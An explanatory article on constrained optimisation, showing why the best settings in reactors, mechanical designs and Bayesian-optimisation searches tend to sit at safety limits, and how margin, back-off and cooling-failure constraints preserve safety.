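# Why the best settings in constrained experiments lie at safety limits, and how objectives can value margin

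## Limits, margins and why the best setting meets a limit

Many experiments and industrial processes yield more when operators raise a setting, such as the temperature of a chemical reactor, the current in an accelerator or the charging speed of a battery. Raising the setting also pushes some physical quantity towards a value at which equipment breaks or people get hurt. Engineers put a limit on that quantity and then look for the settings that give the most output without crossing it. This is a constrained optimisation problem, and in many fields the best permitted setting usually lies on a limit, which leaves no margin.

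The distance between a setting and a limit is the margin. Operators value it because it can keep the process within the limit when a thermometer is faulty or a cooling pump slows down for a minute. An optimiser that maximises output alone will use all of the margin. Whether this does harm depends on where people set the limit and how steadily they can hold the process at it.

### A reactor with a limit of 180 °C

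A hypothetical reactor earns 2 units of money an hour for each degree Celsius of operating temperature. The equipment can run at 100 to 200 °C, but a safety limit forbids temperatures above 180 °C.

The operating point is the temperature T that the operators choose. The objective is the number they want to maximize, here the hourly income f(T) = 2T. The limit is a constraint, conventionally written as g(T) ≤ 0, where g(T) = T − 180. The margin is 180 − T.

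At 150 °C the reactor earns 300 units an hour and has a margin of 30 °C. At 170 °C it earns 340 and has a margin of 10 °C. At any temperature below the 180 °C limit, the reactor could run slightly hotter and earn more without exceeding the limit, so the optimum is exactly 180 °C, where it earns 360 and has no margin. A constraint that holds with equality at the optimum, as this one does, is called an active constraint.

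If the safety engineers raised the limit to 181 °C, the reactor would earn 362 units an hour. The gain per degree, 2 units an hour, is the constraint's multiplier. It is also the price of margin, so an operator who stays 10 °C below the limit gives up 20 units an hour, between 5 and 6 per cent of the income. The equipment's maximum temperature, 200 °C, has a multiplier of zero because it is 20 °C above the optimum. A reactor that could reach 210 °C would earn nothing extra while the safety limit stayed in place.

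### Corners, monotonicity and the optimality conditions

The reactor is a very small linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are straight-line functions of the settings. With two settings, the permitted region is a polygon. The objective has the same slope everywhere, so from any point inside the polygon, some direction improves it. Moving in that direction leads to an edge, and continuing to improve the objective along that edge leads to a corner. Sometimes a whole edge is optimal, including its corners. Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad, in *Economic back-off selection based on optimal multivariable controller*, conclude that when a chemical plant's economics are approximated by straight lines, the optimum lies at a corner of the operating window.

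The value lost by keeping a margin in one quantity also depends on which other limits are active. Suppose the reactor has a second setting, a feed rate F in litres a minute, which earns 3 units an hour for each litre a minute. The pump can deliver up to 40 litres a minute, and the cooling system can cope only while T + 2F ≤ 240. The best corner is 180 °C and 30 litres a minute, worth 450 units an hour, where the temperature and cooling limits are both active and the pump has 10 litres a minute to spare. Raising the temperature limit by one degree now adds only half a unit an hour, because the extra degree earns 2 units directly but forces the feed down by half a litre a minute, which loses 1.5.

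Few real processes are linear. *Principles of optimal design* (Papalambros and Wilde, 2017; first published in 1988) uses a weaker property, monotonicity. A function is monotone in a setting if it only rises, or only falls, as the setting rises. The book's First Monotonicity Principle, stated for maximisation, is that if the objective always rises with a setting, then at the optimum at least one active constraint must stop that setting from going higher. Otherwise, raising the setting a little would improve the objective. The curve can have any shape as long as it keeps rising. If no constraint limits the setting from above, the problem has no optimum, and the modeller has probably left something out.

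Williams (1994), in *Activity Analysis Optimal Reasoning*, uses the same idea to explain the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programs, which can search only corners because everything in a linear program is monotone. His example for the nonlinear case is a hydraulic cylinder, a design problem that Wilde introduced in 1975. The designer wants the slimmest cylinder that can still push with a required force. At a given pressure, a narrower bore pushes with less force, so the best bore is the one that gives only just enough. The designer can therefore tell that the force requirement is active before doing any arithmetic.

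Monotone objectives are common because designers mostly want as little weight or as much yield as possible. The textbook chapter *Constrained Optimization* states that the minimum of most practical problems lies on the boundary of the permitted region. In *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal-Design*, Papalambros (1993) writes that early, rough design models often have as many active constraints as design variables, so the limits alone determine the design. He does not consider this an advantage, because such models offer little insight into trade-offs.

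For smooth problems in general, monotone or not, the test for an optimum is a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. For settings x, an objective f to maximise and constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, they require a multiplier λᵢ for each constraint such that

∇f(x) = λ₁∇g₁(x) + λ₂∇g₂(x) + …

gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢ gᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of a function's rise. The first line means that any slope the objective still has at the best setting points straight into active limits, so no small permitted step improves the objective. The last condition, complementary slackness, requires the product of margin (also called slack) and multiplier to be zero for each constraint. If a limit has margin left, its multiplier is therefore zero, and loosening it slightly would not improve the objective.

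If the limit on the 180 °C reactor were inactive, its multiplier λ would be zero, and the slope of the objective would have to be zero too. The slope is 2, so the limit is active and λ = 2.

The same trial-and-error reasoning works for objectives that have a natural best point. Oregon State University's course note *Constrained Optimization with Inequality Constraints* gives the problem of minimising 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² − 10x₁ − 10x₂ subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 5 and 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6. If neither constraint is active, the lowest point is (0, 5), with a value of −25, but it breaks the first constraint because x₁² + x₂² is 25. If the first constraint is active, the equations give (1, 2), with a value of −20 and a multiplier of 1. At that point 3x₁ + x₂ is 5, so the second constraint has a margin of 1 and a multiplier of zero. The optimum therefore lies on a limit even though the objective has a minimum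 of its own.

Any optimum, even a local one, must meet these conditions, provided the gradients of the active constraints satisfy a technical requirement. The multiplier is also a local quantity. *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Chemical Processes* (Jacobsen and Skogestad, 2011) gives the loss from moving a small distance away from an active constraint as the multiplier times the distance. On a curved objective, the loss per unit of distance changes as the distance grows.

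Prices of this kind can differ enormously within one plant. The evaporator that Nabil and colleagues study concentrates a liquid and earns about 693 dollars an hour in profit at its optimum. There, the product concentration is at its minimum of 35 per cent and the steam pressure is at its maximum of 400 kilopascals. By their figures, one percentage point of margin in concentration would cost about 229 dollars an hour, a third of the profit, if the price held over a change that large. Ten kilopascals of margin in steam pressure would cost about one dollar an hour.

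### Strictly active, marginally active and inactive constraints

An optimum can lie at a limit that does not restrict it. In *How Important is the Detection of Changes in Active Constraints*, Deshpande, Srinivasan and Bonvin use each constraint's multiplier to distinguish the cases. A constraint is strictly active if its margin is zero and its multiplier is positive. It is marginally active if both are zero. It is inactive if some margin remains, in which case its multiplier is zero by complementary slackness.

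The reactor's 180 °C limit is strictly active. It would be marginally active if the reactor's income were instead 360 − 0.02(T − 180)², which peaks at exactly 180 °C. The best temperature would still be 180 °C, but removing the limit would not increase income.

In the reactor with the strictly active limit, running ten degrees below the limit loses 20 units an hour, 2 for each degree. In the reactor with the marginally active limit, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the limit, so it is 0.02 units an hour at one degree and 2 at ten. Deshpande and colleagues prove a related result for a plant whose parameters have drifted by a small amount η, provided that the optimum is unique for each η. If the operators adjust the settings to keep the strictly active constraints active, without violating any others, the loss compared with the new optimum is of order η². If they do not keep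 those constraints active, the loss is of order η, which is much larger for small drifts.

When the optimum lies at limits, Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad's *Online Process Optimization with Active Constraint Set Changes using Simple Control Structures* recommends measuring the limited quantities and using feedback controllers to hold them tightly at those limits. The method has the large practical advantage of needing no model of the plant, since models are expensive to build and never quite right. Control engineers in this tradition see running with almost no margin as a sign of good control.

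### When the best setting stops short of the limit

The argument for zero margin depends on the objective still rising at the limit, but sometimes the objective peaks before the limit. Jacobsen and Skogestad describe what they call a toy example, a reactor in which a raw material turns into both a wanted product and a by-product. Heat speeds up both reactions but speeds up the unwanted one more. The temperature limit is 390 K, which is also the best temperature at a feed of 1 mole per second. At a tenth of that feed, the best temperature is 328.8 K, about 61 degrees below the limit, because most of the raw material reacts anyway at low flow and less of it becomes by-product in a cooler reactor.

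Such a result can be fragile. In that example, Jacobsen and Skogestad first set the limit at 355 K, found that the temperature constraint was then inactive only in a very small range of conditions, and raised the limit to make the range easier to see. Even at 328.8 K, the plant has three other active constraints: product purity, the amount of material in the reactor and a recycle flow that has fallen to zero. A true interior optimum, which has no active constraints, is rarer than a best setting that only avoids one particular limit. The toy numbers do not show how common either is, and Jacobsen and Skogestad mention a comparable process in which the temperature limit is inactive over a much larger range.

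An objective may also turn down because it already contains the price of the harm. Suppose that above 150 °C the 180 °C reactor wears out its catalyst, at a cost of 0.05(T − 150)² units an hour. Income less wear is highest at 170 °C, where it comes to 320 units, against 315 at the limit. Ten degrees of margin now survive, because going from 170 to 180 °C would bring in 20 more units of income and cost 25 more in wear. (Engineers can get a similar effect on purpose with a margin term, a part of the objective that rewards distance from a limit.)

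The margin also depends on where the engineers set the limit. If they had set it at 230 °C, the equipment's range would have stopped the reactor at 200 °C, leaving 30 °C of margin to the safety limit. Monotonicity guarantees that some constraint is active, but not which one. In practice, the more important case is a limit set cautiously low. If real damage starts only at 230 °C, a reactor running at a limit of 180 °C still has 50 °C of allowance, which lasts as long as nobody raises the limit.

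*Constrained Optimization* states that if the minimum did not lie on the boundary, the inequality constraints could be removed without changing the solution. This holds for objectives with a single peak or trough, but can fail for others. Suppose a reactor's income peaks at 160 °C, falls, and then climbs to a higher peak at 195 °C. The best permitted setting may well be 160 °C, with the limit inactive and a multiplier of zero, yet removing the limit would move the optimum to 195 °C. A multiplier of zero means that relaxing the limit slightly gains nothing, but it gives no information about the effect of a large relaxation.

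### Finding the optimum by experiment

In a laboratory nobody has the formula for income, and each trial of a new setting may take hours. Bayesian optimisation is a search method for this situation. It reduces the number of trials needed to find the optimum but does not change where the optimum lies. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, considers it best suited to problems with fewer than 20 continuous settings, in which each evaluation takes minutes or hours, and it tolerates noisy results. The experimenter starts with a few trials and fits a surrogate model to them, usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted result and an uncertainty for every untried setting. An acquisition function combines these two numbers into a score for how useful a trial at that setting would be. A popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which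 a new trial would beat the best result so far, counting outcomes that fall short as zero. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control by Learning Classifiers* (2022), a robotics paper, defines it as the average of max(0, f(x) − y*), where f(x) is the result at setting x and y* is the best result so far. The experimenter runs the trial with the highest score, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out. If trials of the reactor at 120, 140 and 160 °C had earned 240, 280 and 320 units, and the surrogate model captured the trend, the next trials would move towards 180 °C. Expected improvement can also be high only around the best point already found, as in an example in *Profile Bayesian Optimization for Expensive Computer Experiments* (2025), and on a rising objective that point lies close to the limit.

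### Why an optimiser spends margin

The constraint T ≤ 180 only separates permitted temperatures from forbidden ones, so 179.9 °C is as acceptable as 120 °C. The objective 2T rises with temperature, and nothing in the problem improves as margin grows. The optimiser can therefore gain 2 units an hour for each degree of margin it gives up.

The operators see 179.9 °C differently. Suppose the true temperature varies uniformly within 3 °C of the value they set. A reactor set to 180 °C then spends half its time above the limit, while one set to 177 °C never exceeds it. Nabil and colleagues list measurement noise, model errors and disturbances among the reasons a plant has to run somewhat inside its limits. Engineers call this deliberate shift back-off. Operators know they need this margin, but the problem that the optimiser solves does not include it.

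In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about what happens to things that an objective omits. They write about AI systems that receive an incomplete statement of what people want, but the mathematics applies to any optimiser. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person's utility rises strictly with each of them. A feasible state s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises strictly with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the rest. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser receives a proxy objective that rises with only some of the attributes.

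The first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, which would loosen the constraint, and use the room to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the optimisation could not have converged. In one illustration, there are four attributes whose squares may sum to at most 100, and utility is the sum of the attributes. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only two of the attributes, and none can fall below zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a utility of about 14.1.

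The model can include margin by giving the reactor two attributes, income y and margin m. Since income is twice the temperature, y and m trade off under the constraint y/2 + m ≤ 180. The lowest allowed value of m is zero, which is the safety limit, and the objective includes only y. The theorem therefore gives m = 0 and y = 360, as before.

The proof does not use the person's utility, so margin falls to zero whether or not anyone wants margin. The proof does require that giving up margin raises income. In a reactor whose income peaks at 160 °C, going hotter than that no longer raises income, so 20 degrees of margin remain. The optimiser must also run to completion, because a search that stops after fifteen trials may leave a few degrees unused by accident.

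An attribute at its floor can be harmless, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome of their first theorem may not be suboptimal. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising a proxy is certain to push utility below any chosen level. One condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one omitted attribute has a floor low enough for things to become bad before the attribute reaches it. A well-chosen and well-kept safety limit prevents the second condition from being met, because it sets the floor of the margin above the margins at which damage happens. The worst the optimiser can then do to margin is run the reactor at 180 °C permanently. Raising the limit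 to 190 °C lowers the floor by ten degrees, and the optimiser will reduce the margin to the new floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. For a reactor that starts at 150 °C, that would mean leaving it there and forgoing 60 units an hour. The other is to let a person revise the objective at short intervals, before the optimiser has moved far, but this guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes nothing along the way. The first remedy is hard to apply in general because the omitted attributes are presumably many and nobody has a list of them. Margin is an easier case because engineers can name it and often have an instrument that measures it.

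## Nine engineering designs: how often the optimum touches a limit

An objective that keeps rising will run into a limit, but only evidence from practice can show how common such objectives are in engineering. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) checked nine mechanical design problems in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* and found that every global optimum had at least one active constraint.

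| Design | Goal | Settings | Constraints | Active at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bar truss | least volume | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Spring | least weight | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Welded beam | least cost | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gas pipeline compressor | least annual cost | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure vessel | least cost | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Speed reducer | least weight | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Planetary gear train | least error in gear ratios | 9 | 9 | 1 |
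| Rolling bearing | most load capacity | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Cantilever beam | least bending at the tip | 30 | 21 | 1 |

All nine problems are sets of formulas, so a computer can evaluate a candidate design almost instantly. Where the literature already gave the global optimum, Tian and colleagues used it. For the rest they ran CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that repeatedly samples candidate designs and uses the better ones to adjust where it samples next. They allowed it millions of evaluations per problem. The result is an approximate optimum, with no proof that it is close to the true one. That probably matters little for a design with four settings and somewhat more for the cantilever beam, which has 30.

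### The pressure vessel

The vessel is a steel cylinder with a rounded head at each end. The designer chooses the thickness s of the shell, the thickness h of the heads, the inner radius R and the length L of the cylinder, all in inches. The cost of material, forming and welding is

0.6224sRL + 1.7781hR² + 3.1661s²L + 19.84s²R

and the design must respect four constraints:

- s ≥ 0.0193R, because internal pressure strains the wall of a wide cylinder more than that of a narrow one;
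- h ≥ 0.00954R, about half as much, because a rounded head spreads the load in two directions;
- πR²L + (4/3)πR³ ≥ 1,296,000, so that the vessel holds at least 750 cubic feet;
- L ≤ 240.

Tian and colleagues list a lowest cost of 5,885.3. The formulas give that cost for a vessel with a radius of 40.32 inches, a length of 200 inches, a shell 0.778 inches thick and heads 0.385 inches thick. Both thickness rules and the volume requirement hold with equality at these dimensions. The cost rises with each of the four dimensions, so the cheapest design has the thinnest steel the rules allow and no more volume than required.

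The length is 200 inches, 40 short of its limit, but the optimisation's search range must have ended at 200, because a slimmer vessel 240 inches long would cost only about 5,804. The ends of a search range act like constraints, and a count of active constraints can easily miss them.

Margin costs more in the shell than in the heads. Making the shell 10 per cent thicker than the rule requires adds about 573 to the cost, nearly a tenth of the total, while making the heads 10 per cent thicker than required adds about 111.

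By this arithmetic the vessel has three active constraints, where the table lists two. The gap is larger for the welded beam. Its listed cost of 2.445 matches a design with four of the five constraints active: the shear stress in the weld, the bending stress in the bar, the load at which the bar buckles, and a rule that the weld may not be thicker than the bar. Only the deflection at the end has margin, at about 0.016 inches against an allowed 0.25. The published counts therefore look too low in places, perhaps because a numerical search stops slightly short of a limit. Higher counts would strengthen the claim that every optimum has at least one active constraint.

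In the three-bar truss, a frame that must carry a load with as little material as possible, only one constraint is active. The most heavily loaded bar reaches the allowed stress, while the other two are at about 73 and 27 per cent of it. With two settings and one active constraint, the designer can still choose how to divide the material between the bars while staying on the edge of the permitted region.

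### What nine out of nine can support

Tian and colleagues took most of their designs from one published suite of constrained test problems. People who assemble such suites want constraints that make the search difficult, so they would be unlikely to include a design whose limits never matter. The sample is also small. Even if the nine designs were a random sample of engineering problems, finding the optimum at a limit in all nine would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share as low as 72 per cent.

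For several of the nine designs, no computation is needed to show that the optimum touches a limit. The volume of the truss, the weight of the spring, and the costs of the welded beam and the vessel all rise with every dimension, so the First Monotonicity Principle guarantees that a constraint or an end of the range is active at the optimum.

The gear train's objective, the largest error among three gear ratios, appears to contain a sign error. As printed, the formula gives the reverse gear a positive ratio but a target of −3.11. The error can therefore never fall below 3.11, and the search lowers it by making the ratio as small as the constraints allow. The listed optimum, an error of 3.69, is consistent with this. The sign error would make the objective monotone, like others in the set. With matching signs, it would be the only one with a natural best point, and that point may well lie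 inside the limits.

Tian and colleagues restrict their claim to physical constraints, meaning limits that a designer discovers when a trial fails. For example, a wing breaks if it is made too light, and a motor burns out if its voltage is too high. They write that the optimum may lie in the interior if users impose the limit themselves.

The nine designs do not separate the two kinds of limit very well. Someone chose the vessel's limit of 750 cubic feet and the beam's limit of a quarter of an inch. Even the thickness rules resemble those in design codes, which normally keep the allowed stress well below the stress at which steel breaks.

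Whether a limit is active seems to depend more on whether the objective is still rising there than on who set the limit. The reactor with catalyst wear did best at 170 °C, so its 180 °C limit is inactive, but a 160 °C limit would be active. Safety limits are usually set short of the point of damage, at levels where output is often still rising, so they should be active more often than the physical limits behind them. The nine designs cannot show whether this is true.

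### BE-CBO: a search that samples both sides of the boundary

After finding the optima on the boundary, Tian and colleagues built a method that explores it, called BE-CBO (boundary exploration in constrained Bayesian optimisation). The method assumes that testing a feasible design gives a measured performance, while testing an infeasible one shows only that it failed.

The search starts with 10 designs spread over the whole range. It fits a Gaussian process to the performance of those that worked, and trains an ensemble of five small neural networks on which designs worked and which failed. Each network starts from different random weights, so their predictions differ most where data are scarce. Their combined prediction gives C(x), the estimated probability that design x is feasible, and the spread of their predictions gives a standard deviation σ(x).

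The next trial is the design with the highest expected improvement among all those that satisfy

C(x) ≥ 0.5 − σ(x).

The search stops at a total of 200 evaluations.

Suppose the ensemble gives a design a 42 per cent chance of working, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The threshold is then 35 per cent, so the search may try the design even though it is more likely to fail than work. If further trials nearby reduce the standard deviation to 5 points but leave the estimate at 42 per cent, the threshold rises to 45 per cent and the search may no longer try the design. The band on the infeasible side therefore narrows as trials reduce the classifier's uncertainty.

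The search accepts failures because an early classifier is often wrong. With a fixed cut-off at 50 per cent, a good region wrongly classified as infeasible could be excluded for the rest of the search. Tian and colleagues tested this variant and found it about as good as BE-CBO on problems with few settings, but much slower on the 30-setting cantilever beam. They also tried the common method of multiplying expected improvement by the probability of feasibility, which did clearly worse. It typically fails when the model predicts an enormous improvement far inside the infeasible region, so that even a tiny chance of success gives the design a high score. The trial fails, but the classifier had already given it a low probability of success and so hardly changes, and the search proposes nearly the same design again.

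Over ten random starts on each problem, BE-CBO was at or near the top on every problem, and another method slightly beat it only on the cantilever beam. It also found more feasible designs than the other methods on the spring, the gear train and the bearing, because those methods had trouble locating the feasible region.

BE-CBO chooses the design with the highest expected improvement among all those its classifier predicts to be feasible, with no added preference for the boundary. When Tian and colleagues moved the optima of three artificial test functions into the interior, BE-CBO found those too. It goes to the boundary in the nine engineering designs because performance is best there.

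### The price of a failed trial

In these tests, a failure only uses up one of 200 evaluations. Tian and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their method ignores consequences such as material breaking or excessive voltage damaging a motor.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Let a successful trial be worth G and a failed one cost K, and let p be the probability of success. The trial is worth running if pG exceeds (1 − p)K, that is, if

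p > K/(G + K).

If a failure does no harm, any chance of success is good enough. If a failure loses as much as a success gains, p must exceed 50 per cent, and if it loses nine times as much, p must exceed 90 per cent. These thresholds leave out what the experimenter learns from a failure, which is sometimes a lot. Replacing a burnt motor takes money and days of work, and it may change the apparatus enough that results from before and after are no longer comparable. If a failure can injure someone, no plausible G justifies a threshold below a half. Safe Bayesian optimisation addresses this concern by trying only settings that its model predicts to be safe with high probability, and Tian and colleagues consider it less effective at finding the optimum for that reason.

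Pass-or-fail records also omit the margin. An operator with a thermometer can watch a reactor go from 170 to 178 °C and see that the limit is near. BE-CBO gets only the label "feasible" at both temperatures, so it can find the boundary only by crossing it. Its C(x) is a probability and does not show how many degrees remain. Where an instrument measures the limited quantity, there is little reason to discard the reading.

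*Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Vlaswinkel, Antunes and Willems, 2025) uses a more cautious search to tune the fuelling of a simulated two-fuel engine for efficiency, with limits on cylinder pressure, on how fast the pressure rises and on how much the output varies between cycles. The search starts from a setting known to satisfy the limits and rejects any candidate whose predicted probability of violating a constraint exceeds 5 per cent. Even so, it spent its first 50 iterations pushing the known boundary outwards. The active constraint was the one on the engine's output and its steadiness, not either of the pressure limits. The search came within 0.017 per cent of the best efficiency, so caution sacrificed almost no efficiency in this case, though the test was in simulation and put no real engine at risk.

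### Larger benchmarks and real laboratories

*BOCoDe* (Yu, Hatterer and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, on 307 problems, 159 of them from engineering. It tests a method related to BE-CBO that learns feasibility with a classifier, but it does not test BE-CBO itself or count active constraints. On engineering problems with one objective and constraints, the related method reached a feasible design within its budget in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 91 per cent for the best method. On artificial test functions, the rates were 94 and 100 per cent. The result counts only partly against BE-CBO, because the tested method uses a Gaussian process as its classifier and multiplies improvement by feasibility, and Tian and colleagues had found both choices inferior. The best method also had more information, since it models each constraint's numerical value rather than only whether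 a design passed or failed.

The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes two real experiments with constraints. In one, researchers maximised the growth rate of silicon films while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges. In the other, the search had to learn which perovskites, a family of crystals, are stable. Counts of the constraints active at the best settings, like the counts in the table of nine designs, are hard to find for such experiments, so the evidence that real optima lie on limits comes mainly from individual cases.

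*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) reports that constraint violations and poor models of feasibility are the most frequent failures in automated laboratories. Examples include clogged dispensers and mixtures that set too early. Failures waste trials even when no equipment is at risk. In a purely computational search for better molecules in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), 8 of 14 trials were infeasible, which left six results for exploring 144 candidates and four objectives.

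A physical failure can also be misleading. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that a missing measurement after a botched preparation does not mean the design is infeasible, and that a search which treats it as infeasible learns the wrong boundary. If a dispenser clogs by chance during a trial of a good recipe, a classifier like BE-CBO's will mark the recipe and its neighbours as probable failures. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A setting that fails one time in five will usually pass its first trial, and the classifier will then count it as feasible.

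## A chemical reactor that must survive a cooling failure

The limits on the pressure vessel and the welded beam apply to each design as it stands. Chemical engineers sometimes instead limit the temperature a reactor would reach if its cooling failed. An optimiser still pushes the process to this limit, but the reactor's actual temperature stays well below it.

Many speciality chemicals are made in semi-batch reactors. Operators put one reactant, A, in the vessel and pump in a second, B, over several hours. If the reaction gives off heat, a jacket of cooling fluid carries it away. Operators can slow the reaction by slowing the pump, but only after a delay, because B takes time to react and accumulates in the vessel. If the cooling fails, the accumulated B keeps reacting even after the pump stops, and the mixture heats up, which speeds up the reaction. This feedback, called thermal runaway,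 can boil the mixture or start other reactions that release still more heat.

On 19 December 2007, a runaway reaction destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people and injuring 32. *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition*, a talk at the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a loss of cooling as the likely cause.

### Calculating the temperature after a failure

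Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues (1999), in *Optimization of a Semi-Batch Reaction System under Safety Constraints*, worked out how fast operators should pump in B to convert as much A as possible by a fixed finishing time. The pump has a maximum rate and the vessel a maximum volume. If the reactor is to stay at a constant temperature, the reaction must not produce heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The remaining constraint concerns a cooling failure:

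Tcf = T + min(Na, Nb)(−ΔH)/(ρ cp V) ≤ Tmax

Here Tcf is the temperature the mixture would reach after the failure, T is its current temperature, and Na and Nb are the moles of A and B still unreacted. One mole of A reacts with one mole of B, so at most min(Na, Nb) moles of each can react before one runs out. Each mole of A that reacts releases −ΔH joules, where ΔH is the reaction enthalpy, which is negative for a reaction that gives off heat. The numerator is therefore all the heat the vessel could still produce.

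Without cooling, that heat stays in the mixture. The mixture's mass is its density ρ times its volume V, and warming each kilogram by one degree takes cp joules, so the denominator is the heat needed to warm the whole mixture by one degree. Dividing the retained heat by this amount gives the temperature rise.

In one of the two examples, the vessel starts with 0.32 litres of liquid containing 0.5 moles of A, and the coolant stays at 78 °C. The feed is another 0.23 litres containing 0.5 moles of B. The reaction releases 62,000 joules per mole, a litre of mixture needs 1,800 joules to warm by one degree, and the temperature limit, Tmax, is 90 °C. If the operators poured in all the B at once and the cooling failed immediately, the reaction would release 31,000 joules into 0.55 litres of mixture, warming it by about 31 degrees to 109 °C, well above the limit.

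To stay within the limit, the possible temperature rise must be no more than 12 degrees. This allows about 0.19 moles of unreacted B when the vessel is full, but only about 0.11 moles at the start, when there is less liquid to absorb the heat.

### A feed profile that moves from limit to limit

The best feed rate changes during the batch, and so does the constraint that determines it. In general, the optimal profile has up to five phases.

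| Phase | Feed rate | Active constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the pump's maximum | pump rate |
| 2 | adjusted so that the reaction's heat equals the cooling capacity | heat removal |
| 3 | adjusted so that Tcf equals Tmax | temperature after a cooling failure |
| 4 | the pump's maximum again | pump rate |
| 5 | zero | vessel volume |

In phase 3, if the reactor temperature is constant, keeping Tcf constant means keeping the concentration of unreacted B constant. The pump replaces B as the reaction consumes it and adds a little extra because the volume is growing. As A runs low, the reaction slows, so the pump has to slow too.

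Phase 4 begins when the vessel contains more B than A. Extra B then can't add any heat, because A would run out first, so the pump can return to full speed. Neither of Ubrich and colleagues' examples has this phase, because the recipe uses equal amounts of A and B. The example with coolant at 78 °C also has no phase 2, because its reactor temperature is allowed to vary and the heat-removal limit does not apply. By the figures above, the pump runs at full speed for about 40 minutes before Tcf reaches 90 °C.

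Factories often use a constant feed rate instead. To be safe, the rate must be low enough for the worst moment of the batch, so Tcf reaches the limit once and stays below it the rest of the time. The varying profile uses up that margin. In the simulations, the varying profile converted 71 per cent of A in 24 hours, compared with 59 per cent for the best constant rate. In the other example, which holds the reactor itself at 77 °C, the varying profile converted 92 per cent in 30 hours, compared with 73 per cent.

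These profiles follow limits because feeding B faster always helps until the process reaches a limit. In *Optimal Temperature and Feed-Rate Policies for Systems with Two Reactions*, Srinivasan and Bonvin examine whether a side reaction changes this. They conclude that the best feed rate still follows limits in most two-reaction systems, if the reaction rates obey simple power laws.

In one of their exceptions, B slowly decomposes into a by-product, and the amount of by-product in the batch is capped. The best feed runs at the maximum rate for about an hour and a half, then drops to an intermediate rate that balances product against by-product. Without the cap, the pump would run at its maximum until the vessel was full. Even this intermediate rate therefore depends on a limit, though the limit is on the by-product in the finished batch rather than on the feed.

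### The experiment with 2-butanol

The same group tested the method in *Optimal Feed Profile for a Second Order Reaction in a Semi-Batch Reactor*. They pumped 2-butanol, an alcohol, into propionic anhydride at 70 °C, using 2.5 moles of each. The limit on Tcf was 132 °C, the lowest boiling point among the products.

They first measured the reaction rate at 65, 70 and 75 °C, using two kinds of spectroscopy and a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the heat a reaction gives off. The three methods agreed closely. From these data they calculated the optimal profile and replaced its smooth curve with a few steps of constant feed, which are easier to run in production.

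The stepped profile brought Tcf to 132.2 °C. In simulations, Tcf rose to 136 °C if the reaction was 5 per cent slower than expected, and to 135.5 °C if the first feed step was 5 per cent too high. Ubrich and colleagues therefore optimised for 127 °C, a back-off of 5 degrees. By the formula, this lowers the permitted concentration of unreacted butanol by about 8 per cent. The reaction rate is proportional to that concentration, so during phase 3 the reaction also runs about 8 per cent slower for a given amount of anhydride.

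In the experiment, Tcf followed its limit without exceeding 132 °C. The reaction released heat too slowly to reach the cooling capacity, so the heat-removal limit was never active. The reactor reached 60 per cent conversion in about 5.5 hours, compared with about 8 hours at the best constant feed rate, and Ubrich and colleagues put the gain in productivity at more than 30 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the varying profile, because the constant rate let Tcf reach 132 °C with no back-off.

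Mixing everything at the start would have taken only about 3.5 hours. The formula then gives a Tcf of about 220 °C.

### How much margin remains at the limit

Throughout phase 3, the cooling-failure constraint is active, meaning that the optimiser has used all the margin it allows. The reactor is still at 70 °C, 62 degrees below the boiling point that the constraint is meant to keep it from reaching. If the cooling weakens for a minute, the temperature can rise slightly without bringing the mixture near boiling.

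That margin exists because the constraint applies to Tcf. If the engineers had required only that the actual temperature stay below 132 °C, the optimiser could have added all the butanol at once and kept the vessel at 70 °C with the jacket. This would have satisfied the constraint throughout, but a cooling failure would still have boiled the mixture. Because of monotonicity, the optimum lies at a limit under either constraint, so the margin left in ordinary running depends on which quantity the engineers chose to limit.

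The safety margin makes the batch take longer. Bonvin and Srinivasan (2001), in *Measurement-based Optimization in the Batch Chemical Industry*, simulated a similar reactor at 70 °C with Tcf limited to 80 °C. Making 0.6 moles of product took 19.8 hours with the safety constraint and 17.3 hours without it.

Uncertainty about the reaction rate added far more time to the batch. If the engineers knew only that the rate constant was between 0.03 and 0.06, they had to design the feed for the slowest case, and the batch took 31.8 hours. They spent most of the extra time waiting in case the reaction was slow. Measuring the product at the end of each batch and shortening the next one accordingly brought the time down to about 22 hours, even with the cautious feed.

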